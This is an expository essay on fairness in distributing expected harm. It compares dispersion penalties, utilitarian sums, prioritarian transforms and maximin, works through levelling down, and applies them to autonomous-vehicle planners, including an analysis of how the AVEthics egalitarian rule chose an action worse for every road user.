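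To get from gambles to societies, Buchak uses a device from Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls. People choose between societies from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be. The argument has five premises:

1. People behind the veil agree on how good each position in society would be.
2. They think themselves equally likely to occupy each position.
3. They evaluate gambles with a risk function, as above.
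4. They have the most cautious attitude to risk that is still reasonable.
5. Their preferences determine how we should rank distributions.

The worse off should therefore get as much extra weight as the most cautious reasonable person would give to the worse outcomes of a gamble. Harsanyi's choosers maximise expected utility and so favour the highest average, while Rawls's choosers consider only the worst position.

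Buchak supports the fourth premise with a case about an acquaintance's injured shoulder. Heat relieves a muscle spasm but causes intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice does nothing for a spasm and mildly relieves a pulled muscle. The two causes are equally likely. You might reasonably choose heat for yourself, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for someone whose attitude to risk you don't know. Heat would be justified for that person only if a pulled muscle were very unlikely.

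One can accept the shoulder case and still doubt that it settles how to distribute harm, because a person who takes a gamble stands to gain from it, while a victim gains nothing when someone else escapes harm. Buchak replies that this is why individuals may depart from the cautious default in their own lives but a society may not do so on their behalf. The result depends heavily on assuming that default. Buchak notes that if people behind the veil had typical attitudes to risk instead, the rule would give extra weight to the very best off as well as the very worst off.

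The argument also supports other rank weights besides the pairwise penalty, and it doesn't fix λ. Buchak accepts that nobody can say precisely which attitudes to risk are reasonable. The argument covers only positions whose outcomes are certain. If each position carried further risks, a person behind the veil might apply the risk function to the final results rather than to expected harms.

Buchak denies that inequality is bad in itself. She holds instead that "disappointments", the gaps between what people have and what they could have had under another policy, need justifying, and that the worse off are entitled to a stronger justification. Temkin-style complaints are about gaps between one person and another. Both approaches can lead to the same formula, but on Buchak's reading λP does not represent an extra loss to the group, so there is no danger of counting unfairness twice.

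### The pairwise term in driving planners

Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich first proposed combining total risk, pairwise gaps and worst-case harm in 2021. They did not trust the pairwise term, which they call the equality term, on its own, because minimising it would mean accepting two certain deaths over a 1% chance of a trivial injury to one person.

Geisslinger and colleagues described the working planner in a 2022 preprint, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2023. The planner uses averages instead of sums for the first two terms, so that a crowded street does not change their balance with the worst-case term, which depends only on severity, not probability.

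Geisslinger and colleagues ran the three-term planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some taken from recorded traffic and some designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the automated car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, those under the standard planner were the worst. The three-term planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but exposed other road users to much less, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Its advantage was smaller when measured by the harm from simulated accidents, and the two planners caused similar amounts of harm to other road users as a whole. The researchers attributed the discrepancy to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of accidents.

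This comparison can't isolate the equality term's effect, because the selfish planner lacked all three terms and minimising average risk would by itself protect cyclists better than ignoring them. Equal weights also don't give the terms equal influence, because the average and equality terms contain small collision probabilities and the worst-case term doesn't.

In many scenes the equality term may have added little. If only one of n road users faces any risk, P is exactly twice the mean, so both terms rank the available paths identically. If a car and a cyclist are both at risk in a crowd of safe bystanders, P is still close to twice the mean. The terms rank paths differently mainly when few people are present or several face substantial risk.

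A doctoral thesis by the planner's lead author comes closer to a proper test. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran each term as a separate planner in 2,000 scenarios. A combined planner used weights of 0.53 for average risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst case, which came from a survey. The total harm from simulated accidents was as follows:

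| Planner | Automated car | All other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst case | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Combined | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| No risk terms | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Geisslinger concludes that the equality term shifts harm from vulnerable road users to motorised ones. The figures support this, but total harm was 36% higher with the equality planner than with the average-risk planner. Harm to pedestrians and cyclists fell by 0.69 units, while harm to the automated car rose by 5.42.

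The table also suggests that the equality term contributed little to the combined planner's advantage over the selfish one. The combined planner caused 1.91 fewer units of harm to pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish planner, and the average-risk planner caused 1.83 fewer. The rule m + λP combines an average-risk term with an equality term, so using an equality term alone does not test it directly. A direct test would keep the average-risk term, leave out the worst-case term and raise λ step by step.

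Li and Okhrin reused the three terms as a risk cost, rewarding good driving while capping the accumulated cost. They trained their system on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a robotaxi company, and tested it on 75 new scenes. One version used the three-term cost, another counted only the risk to its own car, and a standard system had no risk cost.

At the strictest cap, the average risk to others was 0.071 with the three-term cost, 0.099 with the selfish cost and 0.398 for the standard system. The risk to the car itself was 0.029, 0.041 and 0.082 respectively. Li and Okhrin infer that considerate driving also protects the driver. But the selfish version could in principle have driven the same way, so its higher risk to itself may only mean that it wasn't optimised to reduce risk further once it was under the cap. The same numerical cap may also be stricter for a cost that includes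 worst-case harm.

The advantage also depended on the training method. Without the system's memory component, the three-term cost led to more risk for others than the selfish cost did (0.213 against 0.158 at the same cap). Li and Okhrin tested several such components by removing each in turn, but they did not remove the equality term, so its effect is as uncertain here as in the original TUM test.

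### Absolute and squared penalties in practice

Like the standard deviation, both absolute measures scale in proportion to harm, so λ needs no adjustment when the scale changes. A single bad estimate also distorts the score less than it does with the variance. In the earlier example of ten people, revising the highest harm from 11 to 21 only doubles the pairwise difference, from 2 to 4. With λ set to 0.45, the score starts at 2.9, as it did under the variance rule, and the revision raises it to 4.8 instead of 6.6.

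Random errors in the estimates cause more trouble for absolute differences than for the variance. On average, they inflate the variance by an amount that doesn't depend on how unequal the true harms are, so the excess cancels when we compare two actions with equally noisy estimates. The excess in absolute differences does depend on the true gap, because an error can only widen a gap of zero but is about as likely to narrow a large gap as to widen it. Noise therefore makes equal distributions look unequal while barely affecting very unequal ones.

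The effect can be large enough to change a decision. Suppose every harm in A and C is 20 higher, so that negative estimates are unlikely, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. The true pairwise differences are still 4 and 0, but the measured ones average about 4.78 and 2.26. C's apparent advantage shrinks from 4 to 2.52, so on average the rule favours C only when λ exceeds about 0.4 instead of 0.25. The variances both rise by 3 on average, from 9 and 0 to 12 and 3, so the threshold for a variance penalty stays at 1/9.

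Computing time matters little when a planner scores a fixed list of actions, since any of these measures takes a fraction of a second for a few dozen people. It matters more when the planner must search a continuous range of options, such as ways to divide a budget. If harms change linearly with the decision, an absolute penalty leads to a linear program, a standard type of problem in which the quantity to be minimised and the constraints are all linear. The modeller adds a variable dᵢⱼ for each pair and requires it to be at least hᵢ − hⱼ and at least hⱼ − hᵢ. Minimising then lowers each dᵢⱼ to the absolute gap.

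The variance leads instead to a quadratic program, which solvers also handle well without extra variables. Chen and Hooker's *A Guide to Formulating Fairness in an Optimization Model* (2023) sets out practical formulations for inequality measures and many other fairness criteria. For the pairwise difference, the number of added variables rises from 4,950 for a hundred people to 499,500 for a thousand. The mean absolute deviation needs only one per person, so a modeller with a large population may use it instead, but it does not change when harm is transferred between people on the same side of the mean.

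## The case against any penalty on spread

Squared and absolute penalties both rest on the assumption that gaps between people's expected harms matter in themselves. Utilitarians reject that assumption and add up the harms. Prioritarians reject it too, but they transform each person's harm before adding, so that an extra unit of harm counts more when it falls on someone who already bears a lot. Maximin, a still more protective rule, ranks outcomes only by how the worst-off person fares.

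### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Utilitarians recommended addition long before anyone had a good argument for it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, observe that John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick argued for utilitarianism but took the adding for granted. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived it from assumptions about risk. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, lists three premises, which in terms of harm are:

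1. The ranking of risky prospects by how bad they are for a given person obeys expected utility theory.
2. The ranking of prospects by how bad they are overall obeys it too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Expected utility theory requires a ranking that covers every pair of prospects and contains no cycles. Adding the same chance of a third prospect to both prospects in a pair must not change which is better. It also requires that no outcome be so terrible that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs an ordinary benefit.

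A ranking that meets these conditions yields a numerical scale, with being unharmed at 0 and death at 1. If suffering an injury for certain is exactly as bad for someone as a 30% chance of death, the injury's harm is 0.3.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem with fruit divided between two people, and the same steps work for harm. Suppose Ann faces an injury that would do her harm a, and Bob faces one that would do him harm b. Let W(a, b) be how bad it is overall if both are injured, with W(0, 0) = 0.

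1. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads injures both people and tails injures neither. In the second, heads injures only Ann and tails only Bob. Ann and Bob each have a 50% chance of injury either way, so by the third premise the tosses are equally bad.
2. By the second premise, the badness of a toss is the average badness of its outcomes. The first toss therefore scores ½W(a, b), and the second scores ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b). Since the two are equal, W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b).
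3. While Bob is safe, Ann's injury is exactly as bad for everyone as a probability a of Ann's death. So W(a, 0) = a × W(1, 0), and likewise W(0, b) = b × W(0, 1).

The overall badness is therefore a weighted sum of the two harms. The harms are added because an expected value is itself a sum. To make the weights equal, the philosopher David McCarthy also assumes, in *Probability in Ethics*, that we can compare harms between people and that swapping who suffers which harm makes no difference to the overall badness.

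A dispersion penalty must violate at least one step in this argument. Applied to expected harms, it violates the second step, because it treats a coin toss between two victims as better than certain harm to either. The economist Peter Diamond defended that judgment against Harsanyi. Applied to results, it violates the first step, because it penalizes only the toss that leaves Ann and Bob with unequal harm.

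The case for adding is strongest when choices recur. If the harms in actions A (6, 6, 0, 0) and C (4, 4, 4, 4) are in hundredths of a death, a city that faced this choice a hundred times and always picked C would impose 1,600 units of harm instead of 1,200, the equivalent of four extra deaths. If chance decided each time who landed in which position, everyone would also face worse prospects under C. But often the same people are exposed every time, such as those who live on a flood plain.

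### What the theorem leaves open

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's numbers need not measure well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that Sen concluded neither of Harsanyi's two main theorems was properly about utilitarianism, and that economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to agree without looking further.

Suppose that for Ann, losing a leg is half as bad as death in some sense that has nothing to do with gambling. But she hates taking chances with death, so she would accept at most a 25% risk of it to save the leg. The gamble scale then puts the loss at 0.25, not 0.5. If every injury follows this pattern, Harsanyi's plain sum of harms on the gamble scale adds up the squares of harms on the other scale. So a prioritarian could accept every step of the proof and still say that severe harm counts extra.

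Greaves replies that there is probably no independent fact about what is "half as bad as death". The early utilitarians could rank lives by well-being, but their use of the term didn't determine how to measure the differences between them. Harsanyi was entitled to measure those differences with gambles, and Greaves calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". That seems a fair defence of Harsanyi's vocabulary, but his theorem still supports plain addition only for harms measured through gambles.

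The theorem also assumes a fixed population and agreed probabilities. McCarthy notes that when people disagree about probabilities, a Pareto premise that uses each person's own estimates can favour a prospect that is certain to turn out worse than its rival. McCarthy also thinks the ban on infinitely terrible outcomes is a moral judgment, although writers often treat it as a technicality. Someone may reasonably refuse to risk long enslavement for a slightly better life, however small the risk.

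### Whether a penalty counts severity twice

Suppose people judge a brain injury to be as bad as a 40% chance of death and a fracture as bad as a 2% chance. The brain injury then counts 20 times as much as the fracture before anyone adds a penalty. Squaring both numbers makes it count 400 times as much. If the reason for squaring is that the worst injuries are so bad, a utilitarian can object that the scale already reflects how bad they are. The same objection applies to the variance penalty, which falls most heavily on actions that leave someone with harm far above the mean.

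This reply depends on how an analyst built the scale. A driving algorithm's severity score may double without the injury being twice as bad for the person. Extra weight on high scores may then correct an error in the scale. The reply also does not apply to people who penalise spread because they think unequal treatment is unfair, since unfairness is not a kind of severity.

### Cases where summing looks wrong

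Beckers and colleagues present several problems for the plain sum. In one, two policies each harm 1,000 out of 100,000 people by one unit each. Under the first policy, all the victims belong to one identifiable group, such as poor African-Americans. Under the second, the victims are random. The sum is 1,000 for both policies, but most people would feel very differently about them.

Their fixed penalty for disproportionate harm to a listed group deals with such cases. If the group in this example has 1,000 members, its average expected harm is 1 under the first policy. Under the second it is 0.01, the same as everyone else's. If the margin that triggers the penalty is below 0.99, only the first policy incurs it. A large enough penalty works as a veto, but it makes no difference when every policy disproportionately harms some listed group, because each total then rises by the same amount.

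Defining harm as a shortfall from a default level also changes which action the sum favours, and the result depends on the default chosen. Beckers and colleagues consider a hospital that could save five patients by killing a healthy passer-by for organs. Maximising expected utility seems to favour the killing. If the default is that everyone continues in their current state of health, taking the organs harms the passer-by and refusing harms no one. If the default is instead that the patients recover, their deaths would count as harm, and killing the passer-by would again produce the smaller total.

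The next problem concerns risk more than fairness. A carmaker must choose whether its driverless cars travel at the speed limit, with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash per trip, or at 80% of the limit, with half that chance. Beckers and colleagues set the harm of a slower journey at 0.1 and the harm of a fatal crash at about a million. Expected harm per trip is about 1 at the limit and 0.6 at 80%, yet most people would rather buy the faster car. To match that preference, Beckers and colleagues replace probabilities with weights and give a one-in-two-million chance a weight of zero.

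That explains the preference but doesn't justify it. Over a billion trips, the faster cars would kill about 1,000 people and the slower ones about 500, and a rule that treats each risk as zero would count none of these deaths. Beckers and colleagues themselves describe the opposite mistake. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, presumably because they overestimated the danger of another attack, and more people died as a result. Beckers and colleagues accept that policymakers have to weigh how people react against how they ought to.

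Beckers and colleagues also use weights to resolve a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. Most people think one premature death is a greater harm than five million moderate headaches. They also think the headaches are a greater harm than a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of five million people, since people readily take that risk by driving to buy painkillers. But if the same risk comes from a poisonous gas, they think it is worse than the single death. Beckers and colleagues answer that driving is familiar and the gas is frightening, so people weight the same probability differently and their judgments only appear to be circular. A utilitarian could instead reject the first judgment. The five million drives would cause about five deaths on average, and if curing the headaches is worth that, the headaches outweigh one death.

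Weighting probabilities doesn't reliably protect people from being singled out. Suppose one policy is certain to harm one person by one unit, and another gives each of a hundred people a 1% chance of the same harm. If a 1% chance gets a weight of 5%, the shared risk counts as 5 units of harm and the certain harm as 1, so the rule favours the policy with a certain victim. To favour the shared risk, the weights have to shrink small probabilities relative to large ones. Squaring the probabilities does this, and the shared risk then counts as only 0.01 units.

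### Adding squared harms

Squaring can apply to expected harms of any size, and it gives a simple prioritarian rule. A harm of 8 counts 64 and a harm of 4 counts 16. Taking one unit from a person at 8 lowers the total by 15, while taking one unit from a person at 3 lowers it by 5. The average squared harm is closely related to the variance:

(1/n) Σ hᵢ² = m² + V

To see why, write each hᵢ as m + (hᵢ − m). Its square is m² + 2m(hᵢ − m) + (hᵢ − m)². When we average over everyone, the middle term disappears because the distances from the mean sum to zero, and the last term becomes the variance. The average square is therefore m² plus the variance, so it ranks actions with the same mean just as the variance does, even though we can calculate it without comparing anyone's harm with the mean or with another person's.

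| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harms | 6, 6, 0, 0 | 8, 3, 1, 0 | 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Squared mean | 9 | 9 | 16 |
| Variance | 9 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Average squared harm | 18 | 18.5 | 16 |
| Square root of that average | 4.24 | 4.30 | 4 |
| Worst case | 6 | 8 | 4 |

C comes first, then A, then B. The square root for each action gives the level of harm that, if everyone suffered it equally, would be as bad as that action under the rule. For A this level is 4.24, so the rule allows mean harm to rise by up to 1.24 units to replace A with an equal distribution.

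Luc Bovens, in *The Ethics of Making Risky Decisions for Others*, applies the same idea to benefits, using a formula from Atkinson. In his example, a risky option gives two people expected benefits of 6.7 and 3.4, and a safe option gives each of them 5. The plain average favours the risky option by 5.05 to 5. Atkinson's formula, which here averages the square roots and squares the result, gives the risky option 4.91 and the safe option 5, so a decision-maker who uses it chooses the safe option.

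A prioritarian has to choose a transformation instead of a λ. If we raise each harm to a power between 1 and about 1.7, B ranks first and C last. Above about 1.8, C ranks first and B last. The general idea that severe harm matters more doesn't establish that 2 is the right power.

Prioritarians also disagree with Harsanyi about cases that involve only one person. Suppose a certain harm of 5 is exactly as bad for someone as a fifty-fifty chance of 10 or nothing. If the harm in each possible result is squared, the certain harm scores 25 and the gamble averages 50, so the gamble is worse overall even though it is no worse for the only person it affects. McCarthy thinks such cases express the priority view most clearly. Some philosophers find these conclusions absurd, but Derek Parfit, who named the view, defended them.

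McCarthy's own objection is that the priority view is needlessly complicated. Any overall ranking that fits the priority view's premises also fits Harsanyi's, because a utilitarian can build the extra weight on severe harm into the measure of what is bad for each person. In the example of Ann's leg, the scale already includes the squaring, so a designer who squares scores from such a scale applies the extra weight twice.

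### Considering only the worst off

Higher powers give the largest harm more influence over the total. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) describes the limit for the matching family of functions of benefits as leximin, a version of maximin that compares the worst-off people first and then the second worst off if they tie. Under either rule, C is best, with a largest harm of 4, followed by A with 6 and B with 8.

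Rawls's choosers behind the veil of ignorance don't know how likely they are to occupy each position. McCarthy doubts that this ignorance supports a rule as specific as maximin, since it might make many choices equally reasonable. Harsanyi, in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued that maximin would lead to absurd decisions.

Maximin ranks harms of (6, 6, 6, 6) above (6.1, 0, 0, 0), so following it would mean inflicting a total of 18 units of harm on three people to spare a fourth person a tenth of a unit. Adding the squared harms gives the sensible ranking by a wide margin, since the first option totals 144 and the second only 37. To agree with maximin here, a prioritarian would have to raise the harms to a power of about 84 before adding them. Maximin is more plausible for comparing actions with similar totals, or where a harm is so grave that no number of smaller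 harms could outweigh it.

### Adler's method for regulators

The legal scholar Matthew Adler, in *Risk Equity*, worked out how government agencies could apply transformed sums. American regulators were instructed to consider equity but had no settled way to do so. An executive order on environmental justice directed them to address disproportionate effects on minority and low-income populations. Adler objected that such a test misses inequality among everyone else. If weaker pollution rules kill people with lung disease, some victims will be neither poor nor members of a minority, and the test will not cover them. The group penalty of Beckers and colleagues has the same weakness unless its list is long enough to cover individuals.

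Under Adler's method, the agency estimates the probabilities of different population profiles for the status quo and for each policy. Each profile contains every person's lifetime history of income, health and longevity. A utility function converts each history into a number for lifetime well-being. One candidate function multiplies the value of a person's health in each period by the value of their income in that period, then adds up the results. A social welfare function combines everyone's numbers into a score.

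For that last step, Adler recommends Atkinson's family of functions, which add up transformed utilities. Suppose the transformation is the square root, and a policy would lower two people's lifetime well-being by 5 units each. The score falls by 0.28 for the person whose lifetime total would otherwise have been 80, and by 0.41 for the person whose total would have been 40. The second person's loss counts for more because that person has a worse life.

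Squaring the expected harm from a single decision can't make this distinction, because it treats a healthy rich person who faces a large new danger as worse off than a poor, sick person who faces a small one. Anyone who squares harms because the badly off deserve priority should therefore use Adler's lifetime totals, at least where the data exist. Adler admits that researchers lacked the surveys needed to calibrate the utility function, and suggests leaving health out, or using existing data on what people will pay for it, until the surveys are done. An agency with months to prepare a regulation might be able to estimate lifetime totals, but a car's planner can't know a pedestrian's income or medical history.

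Adler also recommends rank-weighted functions, which include the mean plus a pairwise penalty, so the proposal allows comparisons between people.

### Whether other people's harm should matter

Under a transformed sum, how much one person's harm counts doesn't depend on how anyone else fares. This reflects a condition that Heidari and colleagues call "independence of unconcerned agents", which says that if two options leave someone at the same level, that level should have no effect on which option is better. Together with continuity, equal treatment of everyone and a preference for options that benefit all, the condition implies that the rule adds up a function of each person's level.

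Dispersion penalties violate it. Suppose persons 1 and 2 can either bear harms of 6 and 0 or share the danger and bear 4 each. Persons 3 and 4 will fare the same either way. With squared harm, sharing is always better, because 32 is less than 36. With the mean plus 0.1 times the variance, the answer depends on persons 3 and 4:

| Harm to persons 3 and 4 | Cost if persons 1 and 2 bear 6 and 0 | Cost if they bear 4 and 4 |
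|---|---|---|
| 0 each | 2.175 | 2.4 |
| 6 each | 5.175 | 5.1 |

The rule leaves person 1 to bear everything if the bystanders are safe, but has persons 1 and 2 share the harm if the bystanders each bear 6. A prioritarian will ask why harm to people whom the choice can't affect should change which option the rule picks.

An egalitarian can answer that equality is a relation between people. When the bystanders each bear 6, sharing brings all four people close to the same level, and the variance falls from 6.75 to 1. When the bystanders are safe, sharing leaves two people worse off than the bystanders instead of one, and the variance falls only to 4. Someone who bears 6 while everyone else escapes can also complain of being singled out, which nobody can do when all four bear 6. That person's harm contributes 36 to a sum of squares in both cases. A prioritarian thinks the sum leaves nothing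 out, because on Parfit's view, as McCarthy reports it, being worse off is bad because one is worse off than one might have been.

Heidari and colleagues object that measures of equality can mislead when averages differ. One option gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Equality alone favours the first, although four people would gain from the second and the fifth would lose only 0.02. This is a good reason not to use equality as the only test, but a weak objection to a moderate penalty. If λ times the mean pairwise difference is subtracted from the average benefit, the first option scores higher only when λ exceeds about 0.8. The objection is stronger against larger penalties, some of which also face the levelling-down objection because they can favour harming some people even when no one benefits.

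Broome's individualistic egalitarians count unfairness as a harm to the person who suffers it, so they can add up harms and still take account of how people fare relative to one another. Harsanyi's premises allow this because they place no limit on what can make a prospect bad for someone. On this view, the plain sum of harms is the right rule, and the mistake is to leave unfairness out of the estimates.

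## When a penalty favours an action that is worse for everyone

A penalty on spread shrinks when badly off people gain, but also when well-off people lose. Suppose three villages will share an emergency clinic, and harm is proportional to the distance people travel to it. The villages lie close together on a circle with a radius of 5 km. One possible site is 3 km from two of the villages and 1 km from the third. Another site, at the centre of the circle, is 5 km from all three. A rule that only minimised spread would put the clinic at the centre, although everyone would then travel farther.

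When a penalty favours an action that is worse for everyone, philosophers call this levelling down. Including the mean in m + λD makes this less likely, because extra harm always raises the mean, but if λ is too large, a reduction in the spread D can outweigh that increase.

### The objection and the main replies

The levelling-down objection, named by Parfit, is that making better-off people worse off without helping anyone isn't an improvement in any respect, so equality can't be valuable in itself. Temkin illustrates it in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* with a world in which half the people are blind. If inequality is bad in itself, blinding everyone else would apparently make this world better in one respect, even though it wouldn't help the people who were already blind. Many people find that conclusion abominable.

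Temkin thinks the objection gets its force from a principle he calls the Slogan, which holds that one situation can't be better or worse than another in any respect unless it is better or worse for someone. He rejects the principle because some ideals, such as justice, conflict with it. A world where vicious thugs and decent citizens all lead great lives is less just than one where the thugs fare badly, even if nobody is better off in the second world. If justice can improve a situation in one respect without benefiting anyone, equality might too.

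*Reconsidering the Levelling-down Objection against Egalitarianism* (2001) disputes this diagnosis. It bases the objection on a narrower principle, which distinguishes ideals that tie value to individuals in a particular way from ideals that don't. Someone who accepts that distinction can reject levelling down without rejecting every ideal that conflicts with the Slogan.

Temkin's own reply to the objection is pluralist. He accepts that universal blindness would be better in one respect, because it would remove an unfairness, but he denies that it would be better overall, because sight matters much more than removing that unfairness. He mentions two other replies without pursuing them. One is that equality has value only in some circumstances, and universal blindness isn't one of them. The other is that blinding people is wrong even when it would improve the outcome in some way.

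He also reports an argument by the philosopher Ingmar Persson that prioritarians are in a similar position. They deny that a unit of relief counts the same whoever receives it, so they too judge outcomes by something other than the size of people's gains and losses. That may weaken their right to appeal to the Slogan, but their formulas still don't favour levelling down, because a sum of transformed harms goes up whenever anyone's harm does.

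The most important thing about a decision rule is which action it ranks best overall. *Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection* (2018) discusses a less common version of the objection that concerns that choice, on which egalitarians must sometimes reduce inequality even though no one benefits. The standard answer is again pluralism, which works for the formula m + λD only if every increase in harm that benefits nobody raises m by more than it lowers λD.

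Parfit (2012) thinks we should reject a moral theory that makes implausible claims about which facts can make an outcome better, even if its overall verdicts are right. That is a reasonable demand on a theory of value. An engineer could decline to take a side on it, but should not accept a rule that gives the wrong overall verdict.

### The AVEthics rule

The French research project AVEthics published a rule that, in its own demonstration, favoured an action that was worse for everyone. In *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*, De Moura, Chatila and colleagues (2020) simulated a car that can't stop in time when two pedestrians step into the road. As the car moves into the opposite lane to avoid them, the researchers place an oncoming vehicle directly in front of it, so every available action leads to a collision with that vehicle, the pedestrians or a barrier.

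In ordinary driving, the car follows a cost function with no ethical terms. When it predicts that every action will cause an accident, it switches to an ethical rule. The speeds here were too low to register in the fatality statistics the researchers used, so they set the vulnerability constant in their measure of harm to 1 for everyone. Harm is then simply the change in velocity, in metres per second.

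De Moura and colleagues tested three rules. The utilitarian rule minimises the sum of expected harms. The contractarian rule starts from the action with the smallest standard deviation and then reduces the largest expected harm, as long as nobody else's harm rises. The egalitarian rule, which is meant to reduce both total harm and large discrepancies, minimises

Σ (variance for road user i) × hᵢ

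A variance normally describes a whole group, so it isn't obvious what the variance "for road user i" means, but the meaning can be worked out from the published totals. The table compares two of the five actions listed for this rule. Both steer the car the same way, but the car holds its speed under a5 and accelerates under a10.

| | a5 | a10 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated car | 0.385 | 0.431 |
| Pedestrian 1 | 4.69 | 4.91 |
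| Oncoming vehicle | 0.735 | 0.824 |
| Pedestrian 2 | 0 | 4.60 |
| Published cost | 50.00 | 46.05 |
| Mean | 1.45 | 2.69 |
| Variance | 3.56 | 4.29 |
| Standard deviation | 1.89 | 2.07 |
| Mean absolute deviation | 1.62 | 2.06 |
| Mean pairwise difference | 2.40 | 2.87 |

If "variance" means each road user's squared distance from the mean harm, the four products under a5 are 0.44, 49.16, 0.38 and 0, which add up to 49.97 before rounding. The same calculation gives 46.01 for a10 and comes within 0.3% of the published totals for the other three actions. Multiplying total harm by the ordinary variance would give 20.7 for a5 and 46.2 for a10, which doesn't match the published figures and would have reversed the choice.

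The rule chose a10 because its cost is lower. Yet a10 is worse than a5 for all four road users, and it causes a collision with pedestrian 2, whom a5 would leave unharmed. The simulated car sped up and hit a pedestrian at 4.5 metres per second, compared with 4 under the contractarian rule and 3.1 under the utilitarian rule.

De Moura and colleagues wrote that the egalitarian rule "produces more negative consequences than the other two" in this example, and suggested that a weight other than the variance might give a better compromise. They didn't mention that a10 was worse for everyone, and they said they were not advocating any of the three approaches.

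### Why multiplying goes wrong

The harms under a5 have a lower mean than those under a10 and are less spread out on all four measures. Any rule of the form m + λD would therefore have selected a5, whichever of those measures it used and whatever the value of λ. The mistaken choice of a10 comes from multiplying each person's harm by that person's distance from the mean, not from a concern for equality.

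Under a5, pedestrian 1 is 3.24 above the mean, so the rule multiplies the harm of 4.69 by 10.48. Hitting pedestrian 2 as well raises the mean, which leaves pedestrian 1 only 2.22 above it and reduces the multiplier to 4.92. Pedestrian 1's contribution to the cost falls from 49.16 to 24.17, although pedestrian 1 is slightly worse off. This reduction is larger than the 16.76 the rule adds for pedestrian 2's injury.

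A little algebra shows what the rule measures:

Σ (hᵢ − m)² hᵢ = n × (mV + T)

where V is the variance and T is the average cubed distance from the mean. T is large and positive when one person suffers far more than the rest, and close to zero when half the people suffer and half don't. Under a5, the mV part contributes 20.7 to the cost and the T part 29.3. Under a10, they contribute 46.2 and −0.2. The rule penalises a5 mostly for having a lone victim, and a second victim removes that penalty.

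Equal harm of any size scores zero under this rule, because everyone is at the mean and every multiplier is zero. The rule would therefore favour four equally severe deaths over a bruise for one person and safety for the other three, which would score more than zero.

Evans and colleagues restated the rule in 2023 with an extra weight for each road user, which they call a valence. Designers would set valences to reflect what the public finds acceptable, using criteria such as age group or type of road user. These weights don't fix the rule. If both pedestrians count twice as much as the people in the vehicles, a5 scores 99.1 and a10 scores 86.9, where lower is better, so the extra weight on pedestrians makes the rule favour hitting both of them even more strongly.

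The alternative that Evans and colleagues mentioned, the absolute distance from the mean, does better in this case. The penalties become 16.1 for a5 and 22.2 for a10, so the rule chooses a5. But it still multiplies harm by distance from the mean, so harm that is equal for everyone gets no penalty, however large it is.

The result also conflicts with the project's own ethical theory. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) treats each road user as having a claim on the car's behaviour. Under this theory, reasons for an action must appeal to its effects on individual people, not to how good or bad the outcome is impersonally. No individual in the simulation has such a reason to prefer a10.

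### How large λ can be

Adding a penalty to the mean is safer than multiplying, but it isn't safe at every λ. With harms of (0, 4, 4, 4), one person of four escapes harm. Raising that person's harm to 4 benefits nobody. It raises the mean from 3 to 4 and removes all of the spread, so the rule ranks (4, 4, 4, 4) as better if λ times the lost spread is greater than 1. The lost spread is 1.5 by the mean absolute deviation, 2 by the mean pairwise difference and 1.73 by the standard deviation, so λ must exceed 0.67, 0.5 or 0.58 respectively.

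The same comparison works for any number of people. If one person has no harm and the other n − 1 each have a harm of H, levelling down raises the mean by H/n. The spread that disappears is 2H(n − 1)/n² by the mean absolute deviation, 2H/n by the pairwise difference and H√(n − 1)/n by the standard deviation. Dividing H/n by each of these gives the largest λ at which the rule doesn't prefer the levelled-down distribution:

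| Measure | Limit on λ | 4 people | 10 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute deviation | n/(2(n − 1)) | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Mean pairwise difference | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation | 1/√(n − 1) | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

A rule that stays within these limits never violates the Pareto principle. To prove this, we need to check that levelling down never lowers the penalty by more than it does when only one person is safe. Raising one person's harm by a small amount t always raises the mean by t/n, so we need to find the most it can lower each measure of spread.

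- With the mean absolute deviation, only a person below the mean can lower the spread. If k people are below the mean, the fall is 2t(n − k)/n², which is greatest when k is 1.
- With the pairwise difference, the least harmed person is the lower member of n − 1 pairs. Narrowing all of those gaps by t lowers the average gap by 2t/n, and raising anyone else's harm lowers it by less.
- With the standard deviation, the fall is t/n times the number of standard deviations by which the person is below the mean. Nobody can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations below it.

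The table assumes the greatest possible fall in each case. Larger changes are made up of many small ones, so the same limits apply to them.

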